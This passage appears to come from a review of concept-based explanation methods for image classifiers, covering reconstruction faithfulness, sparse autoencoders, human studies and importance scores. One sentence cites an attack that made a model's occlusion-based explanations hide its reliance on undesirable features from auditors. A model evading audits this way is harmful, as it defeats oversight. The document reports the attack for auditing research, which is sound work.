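NMF only approximates the activations, and a classifier may be very sensitive to small errors in them. Suppose NMF reconstructs (8, 3, 3) as (8, 3, 2.8), and the last layer multiplies the third number by 20 when it computes the score for "police van". The score falls by 4. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so the odds of "police van" against a class that ignores the third number fall by a factor of about 55.

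FACE therefore adds a second term to the factorisation:

minimise ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² + λ · KL( h(A) ‖ h(U Wᵀ) )

Here h is the last part of the classifier, which turns activations into class scores. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities from the reconstruction differ from the original ones, and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much this difference counts. On ImageNet, a λ of 10⁻⁵ improved the faithfulness scores, while values of 1,000 and above made them much worse.

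*FACE* compares its method with CRAFT and with ICE, an earlier method that also factorises activations. All three started from images that the classifier got right. ResNet-34 classified only 40% of the train photographs correctly when given CRAFT's reconstructions, but all of them when given FACE's. The table gives the average divergence between the original and reconstructed predictions, where lower is better. COCO contains everyday scenes, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits.

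| Pictures | Classifier | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO | ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO | MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA | ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE had the lowest divergence throughout. ICE reproduced the activations most accurately in all six cases, but its predictions were always further off than FACE's, which supports the claim that accurate reconstruction alone is not enough. FACE's advantage over CRAFT was small on ImageNet with ResNet-34. *FACE* also gives a mathematical bound on how much the probability of a class can change, but the bound is loose at these values. For an image with a divergence of 0.220, it allows a change of up to about 33 percentage points.

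The added term can change which concepts rank as most important. For rabbit images, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the body fur. For portraits of grey-haired people, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. *FACE* takes this as evidence that the classifier uses facial features, and argues that models have no reason to rely on the cues people would choose.

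This conclusion is stronger than the method supports. In the example with the tyre and the road, both pairs of concepts reproduce the activations exactly, and therefore the predictions too, so the added term is zero for both. The term rules out concepts that distort the predictions, but several different sets may remain. *FACE* includes no study with people, and acknowledges that the new term's effect on how well people understand the concepts is unexplored.

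### Many concepts for each patch

CRAFT and FACE look for a few dozen concepts in one class at a time, while a sparse autoencoder looks for thousands across all classes at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert a list of activations into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and to recover the original list from it. Ideally, each entry in the longer list represents one concept.

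Choi and Lim train one in ConceptScope, their tool for finding biases in image collections. They start from CLIP, which divides a picture into 16 by 16 square patches and describes each patch by 1,024 numbers. For a patch description z, the autoencoder computes

f(z) = ReLU( W_encᵀ z )

and reconstructs z as W_decᵀ f(z). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f(z) has 32,768 entries, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one concept. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, so only a few entries are active for each patch. As in NMF, the patch is a sum of directions with non-negative weights. A patch on a tyre could activate "wheel", "black" and "rubber" together, so the method doesn't need a separate region for each.

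This lets ConceptScope represent some things that a mask can't isolate. Choi and Lim point out that HU-MCD, which relies on SAM's masks, typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". Their autoencoder separates commercial from military aircraft, and landing aircraft from flying ones. Its single entries predicted labels better for objects than for textures or emotions, with F1 scores of 0.83, 0.57 and 0.55 respectively. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

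Most of the 32,768 entries are not usable as concepts. Some respond to several unrelated things. Choi and Lim drop entries that never become strongly active and entries that are active in too many pictures, which leaves 3,103, or about 9%. As with ACE's filter, a dropped entry may still make sense to people or matter to the network.

ConceptScope takes its concepts from CLIP, so other classifiers do not necessarily use them. It can show that 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches, which suggests that a classifier trained on ImageNet may rely on sand. Confirming that a particular classifier does so requires testing it or training an autoencoder on its activations.

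When several concepts can be active in one patch, we can study how they are related. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar autoencoder and calls concept i a parent of concept j if i is nearly always active in the patches where j is. In its results, "ship boat" is a parent of "sailboat". Comparing patches instead of whole pictures matters because cows and fields often appear in the same photograph without one being a kind or a part of the other. Such a hierarchy could show readers that two overlapping concepts are not independent findings, which OCCAM's separate entries for "parrot", "avian" and "macaw" did not show.

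### Rough outlines and missing names

Regions from activations have worse outlines than SAM's masks. A crop is a rectangle, and a heatmap from a 7 by 7 grid becomes blurry when enlarged 32 times in each direction. ConceptScope's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a small logo may fill only one or two. Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope's regions with hand-drawn masks on 2,000 photographs. The regions scored 0.399, where 1 would be a perfect match, against 0.302 for the best maps from a language model that accepts images. Performance dropped for small objects. Blocky or blurry regions at least don't suggest more precision than the method has, but they make it harder to tell whether a region represents "tyre" or "tyre on a road".

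Concepts from activations also come without names. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, show photographs of electric guitars in which FACE's leading concept falls on a different part of the picture each time. Their own method, LAD, chooses the names first. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "maple neck". CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each of 49 places in a picture, which LAD marks one at a time with a red circle. LAD uses these scores as the weights in the factorisation and learns only the directions:

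minimise ½ ‖A − S Wᵀ‖², with S fixed and every entry of W at least 0

For a new picture, LAD keeps W and re-estimates the weights from the classifier's activations. The weights are then no longer tied to CLIP's scores, so a concept's name is correct only if its learned direction still represents the phrase. Akash and colleagues show that the scores change considerably at this stage, and regard this as proof that the classifier ultimately determines them. It may also mean that some concepts no longer match their names. As with ConEx, the list of phrases limits what the method can find.

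Concepts can also be named afterwards. Choi and Lim had GPT-4o name each concept from the five pictures in which it was strongest, which cost about $7 in total. As a check, they had LLaVA-NeXT do the same. The two sets of names were similar on average, but GPT-4o called one concept "knitted fringe" where LLaVA-NeXT called it "textured", and another "convertible cars" where LLaVA-NeXT called it "vehicles". Both names may be correct for the pictures, but they would lead a reader to different beliefs about the network. Neither a good reconstruction nor agreement between two language models guarantees that different people will understand a concept in the same way.

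## Whether people find the segments meaningful

To learn how people understand a concept, researchers have to ask them. The designers of several explanation methods have done so, but with different tasks, and a method can do well on one task and badly on another. Each task also leaves something untested, because participants can succeed without it, and this limits what a good result shows.

| Task | What a good result suggests | What people can succeed without |
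|---|---|---|
| Spot the image that doesn't belong with the others | The examples of a concept look alike | Knowing what the examples show |
| Choose between a concept's segments and random segments | The segments form a visible group | Knowing what the group shows |
| Describe a concept in a word or two | Different people give it similar meanings | Being right about the classifier |
| Match a region of a new picture to one of several concepts | Each concept is uniform and distinct from its rivals | Having a word for the concept |
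| Pick or rank the clearest explanations | People like one explanation better than others | Understanding any of them |
| Predict the classifier's answers on new pictures | The explanation taught people something true about the classifier | Agreeing on what the segments show |

### Spotting the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency by showing people six images at a time, one of them "conceptually different from the rest". After four practice questions, about 30 participants answered 15 questions on ACE's concepts and 15 on hand-labelled concepts from Broden. On average, they picked out the different image in 14.9 of the ACE questions (99%) and 14.6 of the Broden questions (97%). The result shows that ACE's examples look alike, but the questions were evidently too easy to separate good concepts from excellent ones, so the gap of 0.3 questions doesn't mean that ACE's concepts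 are more coherent than the hand-labelled ones.

The task's difficulty depends on where the intruder comes from. The experiment in *CRAFT* used five crops, four from one concept and an intruder from a different concept of the same class, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The participants were 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people, all volunteers. Many of the experts probably knew the field through the researchers' own laboratory or company, where the study was advertised.

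| Crops taken from | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| A concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| A sub-concept from an earlier layer | 74.8% | 67.0% |

The gain from sub-concepts was statistically significant for the lay people (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18). The scores are far below ACE's 99%, but CRAFT's concepts aren't necessarily less coherent. Ghorbani and colleagues don't specify how closely related their intruders were, and a zebra's stripes among five car wheels would be much easier to spot than one part of a chainsaw among crops of another part.

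In a second experiment in *CRAFT*, participants saw a crop that belonged both to a concept and to one of its sub-concepts, and decided which of the two groups it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and lay people 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is also evidence about coherency. A sub-concept is a narrower selection of crops, so a matching crop will tend to seem a better fit there, whether or not the viewer can tell what the crops have in common.

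Two people can pick the same intruder for different reasons. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a survey of 72 people that used whole pictures instead of segments. In one example question, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thought the concept was "mammal" and someone who thought it was "pale fur" would both answer correctly, so people can score highly on this task while completely disagreeing about what the concept means.

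### Recognising and naming a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues' second experiment was meant to test meaningfulness. In each of 15 scored questions, 30 people compared four segments from one ACE concept with four random segments from pictures of the same class. They had to choose the more meaningful set, and chose the ACE concept 95.6% of the time.

Two features of the design weaken this evidence. The random segments were unrelated to one another, so participants could choose correctly by noticing which four pieces looked alike. They would probably choose four identical grey patches over a piece of door, some sky, a hand and a kerb, even if they couldn't tell what the patches were. Participants also saw the photograph each segment came from, which makes a segment easier to identify.

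Participants then gave one word to describe the option they had chosen. On average, 56% (55% in a figure caption in the paper) gave the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and 77% gave one of the two most frequent words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If all 30 answered, about 46% of the 435 possible pairs of participants agreed on the word. The disagreement matters if the classifier responds to faces, because a reader who thinks of the concept as "person" will expect the classifier to respond to someone seen from behind.

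It is hard to judge whether 56% is high. People often use different words for things they understand in the same way, so some of the variation will come from word choice. Ghorbani and colleagues used hand-labelled concepts as a comparison for the intruder questions but not for naming. ACE's 56% would look good if people had agreed on a single word for 60% of the hand-labelled concepts, but poor if they had agreed on one for 95%.

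Naming can also miss concepts that people do understand. Instead of asking for names, the survey in *FaCT* (2025) had participants look at 46 collections of images and rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent each concept was. The instructions included an example that was "visually clearly interpretable" although it might be difficult to find a word for it. Another example showed how highlighting can rule out a wrong reading. The collection seemed at first to be about the colour black, but the highlighted area covered only part of each black region, so black couldn't be the concept. Without the highlighting, a viewer might have confidently given it the wrong name.

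The number of examples affects the answers too. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, cites earlier research in which people described groups of images more abstractly than single images. Someone may therefore use a different word for four segments together than for any one of them.

Müller's own experiment suggests that people can also understand a set of examples too narrowly. The 33 participants rated a system that classified railway scenes with people in them as dangerous or not. With each decision they saw a set of image snippets, supposedly showing what the system had recognised in the scene. The system was not real, and Müller put the sets together by hand to control how they differed from the scene. Some sets showed the same action in the same position relative to the tracks. Others kept the position but mixed several actions, as a system might if it had learned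 the general idea of a person on the tracks.

Müller expected people to value this kind of generalisation, but they rated the system lower than when the snippets matched exactly, and about as low as when every snippet showed the same wrong action. They did react strongly when the snippets showed the wrong position relative to the tracks. People may therefore miss a general concept if its examples vary in ways that don't matter to the classifier. This is a problem for using coherency ratings to measure quality, since a broad concept may be what a good classifier should have learned.

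### Matching a region to rival concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of methods. They tested HU-MCD, which groups SAM's segments, against ACE and against MCD, the method by Vielhaben and colleagues that HU-MCD builds on. MCD groups the cells of the classifier's feature maps, so its regions are blocky and may not follow object borders.

The researchers recruited 41 participants online. Each participant saw five of ten ImageNet classes and answered one question per method for each class. A question showed a test picture with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class. The five were chosen at random from the method's ten most influential concepts for that class, and each was illustrated with typical examples. Participants chose the concept they thought the region belonged to. They also marked the concepts they recognised and described each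 of those in one or two words.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognised and described differently from their rivals | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

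Guessing one concept out of five would be right 20% of the time. But participants could pick up to three concepts, or none, when they were unsure. If an answer counted as right whenever it included the correct concept, guessing would score higher than 20%, and MCD's 31.2% might not be much better than chance. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20% overall, which removes careless participants but may also remove careful ones who found the concepts meaningless.

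The last two rows measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning, even if the words differ. Grobrügge and colleagues converted each description into a list of numbers with GloVe, which gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. They then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical ones. Any two words about the same kind of animal or vehicle will be somewhat similar, so the difference between the rows is more useful than either row alone. Descriptions of the same concept were more alike than descriptions of different concepts by 0.21 for HU-MCD, 0.10 for ACE and only 0.03 for MCD. People could often recognise something in an MCD concept, but they described the concepts it was compared with in almost the same way.

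These scores include only concepts that participants recognised, since they didn't describe the others. That leaves out more than half of ACE's concepts. Agreement on ACE's concepts is therefore probably lower than 0.39 suggests, unless people who find the same concept meaningless are counted as agreeing.

### Why ACE scored 99% in one study and 43% in another

The matching task itself is part of the reason. Spotting an intruder only requires seeing that five images out of six are alike. Matching requires working out what the highlighted region shows, what the examples of each of the five concepts have in common, and which concept fits best, and a mistake at any point can lead to a wrong answer. The method also determines which answer counts as right. If it has put a region showing mostly road into its "tyre" concept, a participant who sensibly chooses "road" gets the question wrong.

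The wrong options in the matching questions were also much more similar to the right one, because all five concepts came from one class and ACE can return near-duplicates. People could easily pick out a piece of a ship as the intruder among segments from any one of ACE's three ocean-surface concepts. But if all three concepts were among the five options in a matching question, most people would have to guess between them.

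Duplicate concepts can't explain all of ACE's shortfall. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts with a distinct description, ACE's share of recognised concepts fell by 7.8 percentage points, from 45.7% to 37.8%, while MCD's fell by 11.9 points. Most of ACE's shortfall existed before this step, because participants didn't recognise 54% of its concepts.

The choice of concepts probably contributed to that. Ghorbani and colleagues' assurance about incoherent concepts applies only to the five most important concepts in each class. If candidates are drawn at random from the top ten, on average half would rank sixth or lower. The studies also used different participants and a different set of ten classes. In each study, the researchers were testing their own method against alternatives.

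The 43% figure is more relevant to someone using ACE to understand a classifier, who sees a list of concepts from a single class and has to tell them apart, much as in the matching task. The 99% figure shows only that the examples within a concept belong together.

SAM's human-like outlines may explain HU-MCD's advantage, as Grobrügge and colleagues argue, but HU-MCD also differs from ACE in its clustering algorithm, number of clusters and how it hides a segment's surroundings from the classifier. Testing HU-MCD with superpixels would have shown how much of the gain comes from the outlines.

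### Picking a favourite explanation

Knab and colleagues isolated the effect of the segments by running LIME on the same pictures with SAM's segments and with those of four superpixel algorithms, which they adjusted to produce about as many segments as SAM. Their 87 participants ranked the five resulting explanations for each of 20 pictures, with 5 as the best score. Of the participants, 59 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 28 were people near the research group who took part without pay.

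| Segments | Average score | Times ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 4.16 | 1,042 |
| Felzenszwalb's method | 3.25 | 253 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 |
| Watershed (another superpixel algorithm) | 2.59 | 205 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 |

SAM's segments came first in 60% of the 1,740 rankings and had an average score of 4.16. Because the scores are ranks from 1 to 5, the averages for the five explanations always add up to 15, and the overall average would be 3 even if participants had understood none of them. The scores therefore show that people preferred SAM's segments to the others, but not whether they understood them.

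The wording of the question also favoured whole objects. Knab and colleagues asked participants to arrange the images that "best explain the concept", and named the classifier's prediction after that phrase. If the prediction is "airliner", a neat cut-out of the aeroplane is the natural choice. Someone who has never seen the classifier can't know whether it relied on the aeroplane, the runway or the sky.

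SAM doesn't always separate an object from its background. Given a photograph of a hermit crab that is hard to see against the sand, SAM returned the whole picture as one segment, while SLIC produced segments that LIME could use. Knab and colleagues chose the 20 pictures for their study from a set of 100 that included no hermit crab.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test of Explain Any Concept with six graduate students in relevant fields. They took 100 pictures each from ImageNet and COCO and explained every picture with their own method and seven older ones. Three of the students looked at each picture and chose the explanation they found most understandable. At least two of the three agreed on 184 of the 200 pictures, and their choice was Explain Any Concept for 137 of those (74.5%). DeepLIFT came second, with 13 pictures.

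The students clearly shared a preference, since three people choosing at random from eight options would agree at this level on only about a third of the pictures. But six people from one field are a small and unusual sample, and they worked quickly. Each judged 100 pictures in about 45 minutes, which is about 27 seconds for each picture and its eight explanations.

The main weakness is that a preference doesn't show what a person has understood, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Neither study included a question about what the segments showed, so participants could choose the tidiest picture. People also tend to like explanations that match what they already believe, which is why Colin and colleagues instead measured how well people could predict the classifier's output. A segmentation model trained on human outlines has an advantage when people judge segments by appearance, whatever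 the classifier does.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

In Colin and colleagues' test, participants go through three rounds. In each, they study five pictures with the classifier's answers and, depending on their group, an explanation. They then predict its answers on seven new pictures without any explanation. Hiding the explanation at this stage matters, because otherwise it could give the answer away. The usefulness of an explanation method is

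utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

*CRAFT* applies this test to concepts, with 22 to 32 people for each kind of explanation. It tests both the full method and a version without the heatmaps that show where each concept is in a picture, which makes the comparison with ACE fairer.

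| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best saliency method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

By the third round of the husky and wolf task, people trained with CRAFT's full explanations predicted the classifier's answers correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ACE and 62.9% without explanations. Most people expect such a classifier to look at the animal, so they must have learned from the explanations that this one relies on snow and grass as a shortcut. Snow and grass are easy to recognise in a crop, so the task shows what concepts can do under good conditions.

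For the leaves, the classifier had to separate two plant families that people can't tell apart by the leaf's outline. CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best saliency method scored 1.13. That difference is too small to mean much, particularly because the scores for saliency maps and for no explanation came from earlier work by Colin and colleagues with other participants.

On the fox task, no explanation method beat the baseline of giving people no explanations. Participants had to predict whether a classifier would label each photograph "kit fox" or "red fox", and the classifier had mislabeled half of the photographs. People trained with ACE were right 46% to 48% of the time, slightly below chance. People given CRAFT's full explanations started at 56.5% and fell to 49.4% by the third round, while people without explanations stayed around 60%.

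Colin and colleagues had found that saliency maps helped least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, and suggested that people might also need to know which features the classifier uses there. Concepts are supposed to supply that information, yet they didn't help here, which counts against this explanation. One possible reason is that a crop of a fox's ear shows the same ear that a saliency map would highlight, so the viewer still has to guess whether its width, its shape or something else counts. Another is that concepts describe what usually supports a class, while mistakes may depend on something unusual in one photograph.

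The failure doesn't show that the fox concepts were meaningless, because participants may have recognised every ear and snout and still been unable to predict the answers. Success is easier to interpret, since people could hardly have learned the husky classifier's shortcut from segments they couldn't make sense of.

### Evidence for each clause of the definition

The second clause of meaningfulness is that different people should associate similar meanings with a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues measured this directly with a naming task, and Grobrügge and colleagues did so with description scores. Both studies found partial agreement on ACE's concepts, and Grobrügge and colleagues found more on HU-MCD's. Müller's experiment provides less direct evidence, showing that people can miss what varied examples have in common.

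The intruder tests and the choice between a sub-concept and its parent are about coherency instead. The choice between a concept and random segments is also mostly about coherency, although Ghorbani and colleagues present it as a test of meaningfulness. Matching depends on coherency and on how distinct the concepts are. The preference studies support neither clause of the requirement. The prediction test supports the first clause, but only indirectly and only where people succeeded.

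Almost no study tests whether people find a segment meaningful on its own. Ghorbani and colleagues showed participants four segments along with the photographs they came from. Grobrügge and colleagues came closest by asking about recognisable concepts, but people answered for sets of examples. The studies by Knab and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues showed the selected segments in their original positions, often several at once, so viewers could use the arrangement as a clue.

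A direct test would be easy to run. People in one group would each see one segment on a plain background and describe it in a word or answer "can't tell". A second group would do the same with the original photograph beside the segment. The difference between the groups would show how much of a segment's meaning comes from its surroundings. It would probably be small for a police logo and large for asphalt, and agreement would probably fall below the 56% reported for ACE.

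## Whether the model relies on the segments

People may recognise a segment that the classifier ignores, such as the asphalt under a police van. Explanation methods give each segment or concept an importance score to estimate how much the classifier relies on it. Researchers then check these scores, usually with deletion and insertion tests. Both the scores and the tests can mislead, even when the segments are easy to recognise.

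### Four importance scores

ACE scores its concepts with TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues. TCAV trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of a concept's examples from those of random pictures. The weights of that classifier form a direction v in activation space that points towards the concept. For a picture x with activations a(x), the program computes how the score of class c would change after a tiny step in that direction:

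S(x) = ∇h_c(a(x)) · v

h_c is the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class c, and ∇h_c lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a tiny step towards "tyre" raises the "police van" score in 45 of 50 pictures, "tyre" gets 0.9.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures in which a step towards a concept raises the class score, regardless of how much it rises. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the lights were more important than the seats for the class "carousel", which means that a step towards "lights" raised the class score in a larger share of pictures. The seats could still have the larger effect in most pictures.

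Explain Any Concept uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Sun and colleagues treat the n segments of a picture as players who earn the class probability together. If u(S) is the probability when only the segments in S are visible, the value of segment i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, the program reveals the segments in random order, notes how much the probability rises when segment i appears, and averages over all orders. The values of all segments add up to the difference between the full picture and the fully hidden one. Twenty segments already allow more than a million sets, so Sun and colleagues estimate the values from 50,000 random samples.

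*CRAFT* scores concepts with total Sobol indices. The program multiplies each concept's weight by a random factor between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered weights, and records the class score Y. The index of concept i is

T_i = E[ Var(Y | all factors except i's) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is how much the score varies, on average, when only concept i's factor changes. The denominator is how much it varies when all the factors change. Because variance has no sign, a concept that lowers the score can get as high an index as one that raises it.

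OCCAM (Russo et al.) uses the simplest score, the drop in the class score after removing one concept.

An invented example shows where the scores differ. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a van a "police van" probability of 0.9 when the tyre and the logo are visible, 0.5 with only the logo, 0.3 with only the tyre and 0 with neither. A second van has a logo and a light bar, and either one alone is enough for 0.9. For the Sobol indices, each concept is fully present or fully absent with equal probability.

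| Picture | Segment | Drop after removal | Shapley value | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First van | Tyre | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| First van | Logo | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Second van | Logo | 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Second van | Light bar | 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

All three scores rank the first van's logo above its tyre. On the second van, removing only the logo or only the light bar changes nothing because the other still supports the prediction, so the removal score is zero for both. Shapley values and Sobol indices are nonzero for both because they also cover the cases where the other segment is hidden. Ghorbani and colleagues' definition of importance would also exclude both segments because neither is necessary, although the classifier fails when both are removed.

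### A tiny step and a complete removal

Ghorbani and colleagues' definition depends on whether the prediction would fail without the concept, but TCAV measures sensitivity, which is how the score responds to slightly more of the concept. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) lists these as separate ways to perturb a model's activations, one adding a near-zero amount of the concept and the other removing all information about it.

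A concept's TCAV score can understate or overstate how much removing the concept would change the classifier's predictions. Suppose the "police van" score rises with the visible amount of tyre and levels off once one whole tyre is in view. In pictures with two clear tyres, a tiny step towards "tyre" doesn't change that score, so those pictures add nothing to the TCAV score for "tyre", even if the classifier would fail without any tyres. If a bit more blue sky raised the "police van" score slightly in every picture, "sky" would get the maximum TCAV score of 1, even if removing the sky never changed a prediction.

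TCAV scores can also mislead when a class depends on a combination of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of XOR, where a class applies when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. More of A supports the class in pictures with only A, but counts against it in pictures with only B, since having both would rule the class out. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, A and B each get a TCAV score of 0.5, about what an irrelevant concept would get, even though the class depends only on A and B.

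Yeh and colleagues' example is artificial, and nobody has measured how often image classifiers behave this way. Besides using TCAV, Ghorbani and colleagues checked their ranking by adding and removing concepts. This is closer to a test of necessity, but it requires some way to hide part of a picture.

### Hiding a segment or showing it alone

A network needs a value for every pixel, so a program can't leave a region out. ACE fills the area around each segment with a grey of value 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many such fill colours are not neutral. The outline can also mislead a classifier, as with the oval that one took for a balloon. A round grey hole under a van still suggests a wheel, so the score may hardly fall even if the classifier relies on wheels.

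Inpainting, which paints a plausible background over the hidden region, avoids the grey patch but may restore what it should hide. If a program removes some of a zebra's stripes, a good inpainting model may continue the surrounding stripes into the gap. Russo and colleagues checked OCCAM's inpainting with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of pictures and is zero when they match. The distance was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. They conclude that the score falls because concepts are missing, not because the pictures are damaged. The low distances make gross damage unlikely, but they describe whole collections, so they can't show that each repair removed one concept and changed nothing else.

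Kumar and Ahuja raise a more serious worry for auditors, citing an attack in which researchers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic, partly hidden inputs. The model kept using undesirable features on real inputs, but explanations based on hiding parts of the input no longer revealed this.

In HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues tried to avoid filling in hidden pixels. They adapted an input-masking technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi, which gives the network a mask along with the picture. At each layer, the technique discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels.

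A network processes an image in small windows of pixels, some of which cross the border of a segment. Discarding all of those windows would shrink the visible area with every layer, while keeping them would let in hidden pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi pad the border with averages of the nearest visible pixels. But SAM's outlines follow objects so closely that this padding would surround a tyre with more tyre colour and erase its round shape. HU-MCD therefore lets the first layer process the real picture and applies the mask only afterwards. In ResNet50, whose first layer uses windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the network then also receives information from a narrow band around the segment. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the picture, the program first shrinks it by the window size, because otherwise a segment of sky could reveal the outline of the aeroplane cut out of it.

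To measure what input masking contributes, Grobrügge and colleagues replaced it with two kinds of grey filling. One kept each segment at its original size, and the other cropped and enlarged it as ACE does. Input masking gave the best deletion and insertion curves for ten ImageNet classes. The two grey versions performed about equally, which surprised the researchers because a small segment at its original size leaves most of the picture grey. They infer that changing a segment's size and proportions also worsens the results.

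According to Kumar and Ahuja, HU-MCD's deletion test also hides concepts by input masking. Some of the gain from input masking may therefore come from the test itself, which may favor a version that forms and scores its concepts with the same technique.

### Adding and removing ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures from their 100 classes. They added or removed the concepts in each picture in order of their TCAV scores. With only the top five concepts visible, the classifier reached about 80% of its original accuracy. With the top five removed, it misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly.

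They also tried a random order and the reverse order for comparison. These comparisons control for the number of concepts but not their area. If the top concepts tend to fill more of the picture, removing them will lower accuracy more, whatever they show. Grobrügge and colleagues account for area by plotting accuracy against the share of hidden pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues then tested whether the classifier could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 pictures by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The classifier named the right class for more than 80% of these pictures in 20 of the 100 classes, and for more than 40% in more than half of the classes. For example, scattered basketball jerseys or patches of zebra skin were enough for it to name the right class. The paper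 gives the chance rate as 0.001%, but guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, which is still far below these results.

The stitched pictures test sufficiency. They show that the concepts can produce the prediction, and that in several classes the network hardly depends on the layout of the object. They don't show whether the network depends on those concepts in an ordinary photograph, where a zebra also has a head, a mane and a savannah behind it. In nearly half of the classes the result was 40% or lower, so for many objects four concepts without their arrangement were often not enough.

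ACE did less well in HU-MCD's tests. Grobrügge and colleagues used a ResNet50 and 50 validation pictures from each of their ten classes. HU-MCD outperformed ACE and MCD in deletion and insertion, and ACE's insertion results were close to random. The two studies' results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different classifiers and classes, and Grobrügge and colleagues added or removed only concepts that occur in at least 75% of the pictures.

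It is also hard to attribute HU-MCD's lead to SAM's segments, because the methods also differ in other ways. ACE uses one TCAV ranking of concepts for a whole class, while HU-MCD ranks them separately for each picture. The order should differ between a picture of a van from behind and one from the side, and only HU-MCD can change it. Grobrügge and colleagues also followed each older method's original implementation. If that included its way of hiding concepts, the curves reflect differences in hiding techniques as well as in rankings.

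### Insertion and deletion with SAM's segments

Sun and colleagues compared Explain Any Concept with older methods run on superpixels. The table gives the average area under the insertion and deletion curves for a ResNet50 classifier, multiplied by 100.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | COCO insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Any Concept | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
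| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| CRAFT | 60.4 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 44.9 |

Sun and colleagues call DeepLIFT the second-best method on insertion, but LIME is second in their own table. Their method's lead is therefore 6.8 points on ImageNet instead of 8.2, and 4.4 on COCO instead of 5.2. On deletion, DeepLIFT is narrowly second, and the lead is only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO.

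The older methods differed from Explain Any Concept in their scoring as well as their segments. Sun and colleagues tested the scoring separately by replacing their stand-in model with a plain linear one. The insertion score fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO. Much of the lead over LIME could therefore come from the stand-in model rather than SAM. The two sets of results are hard to combine, though, because the full method's deletion score on ImageNet is 23.8 in one and 12.5 in the other.

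Knab and colleagues isolated the effect of the segments better by running LIME with the five kinds of segment from their user study. Each explanation had up to three segments. The table shows how often hiding the explanation changed the prediction of the classifier EfficientNetB4 on 100 ImageNet pictures, and how often the explanation alone preserved it. Higher is better for both. A lower compactness score means a smaller explanation.

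| Segments | Hiding changes the prediction | Explanation alone preserves it | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 | 77 | 0.17 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 |
| Felzenszwalb's method | 43 | 71 | 0.12 |
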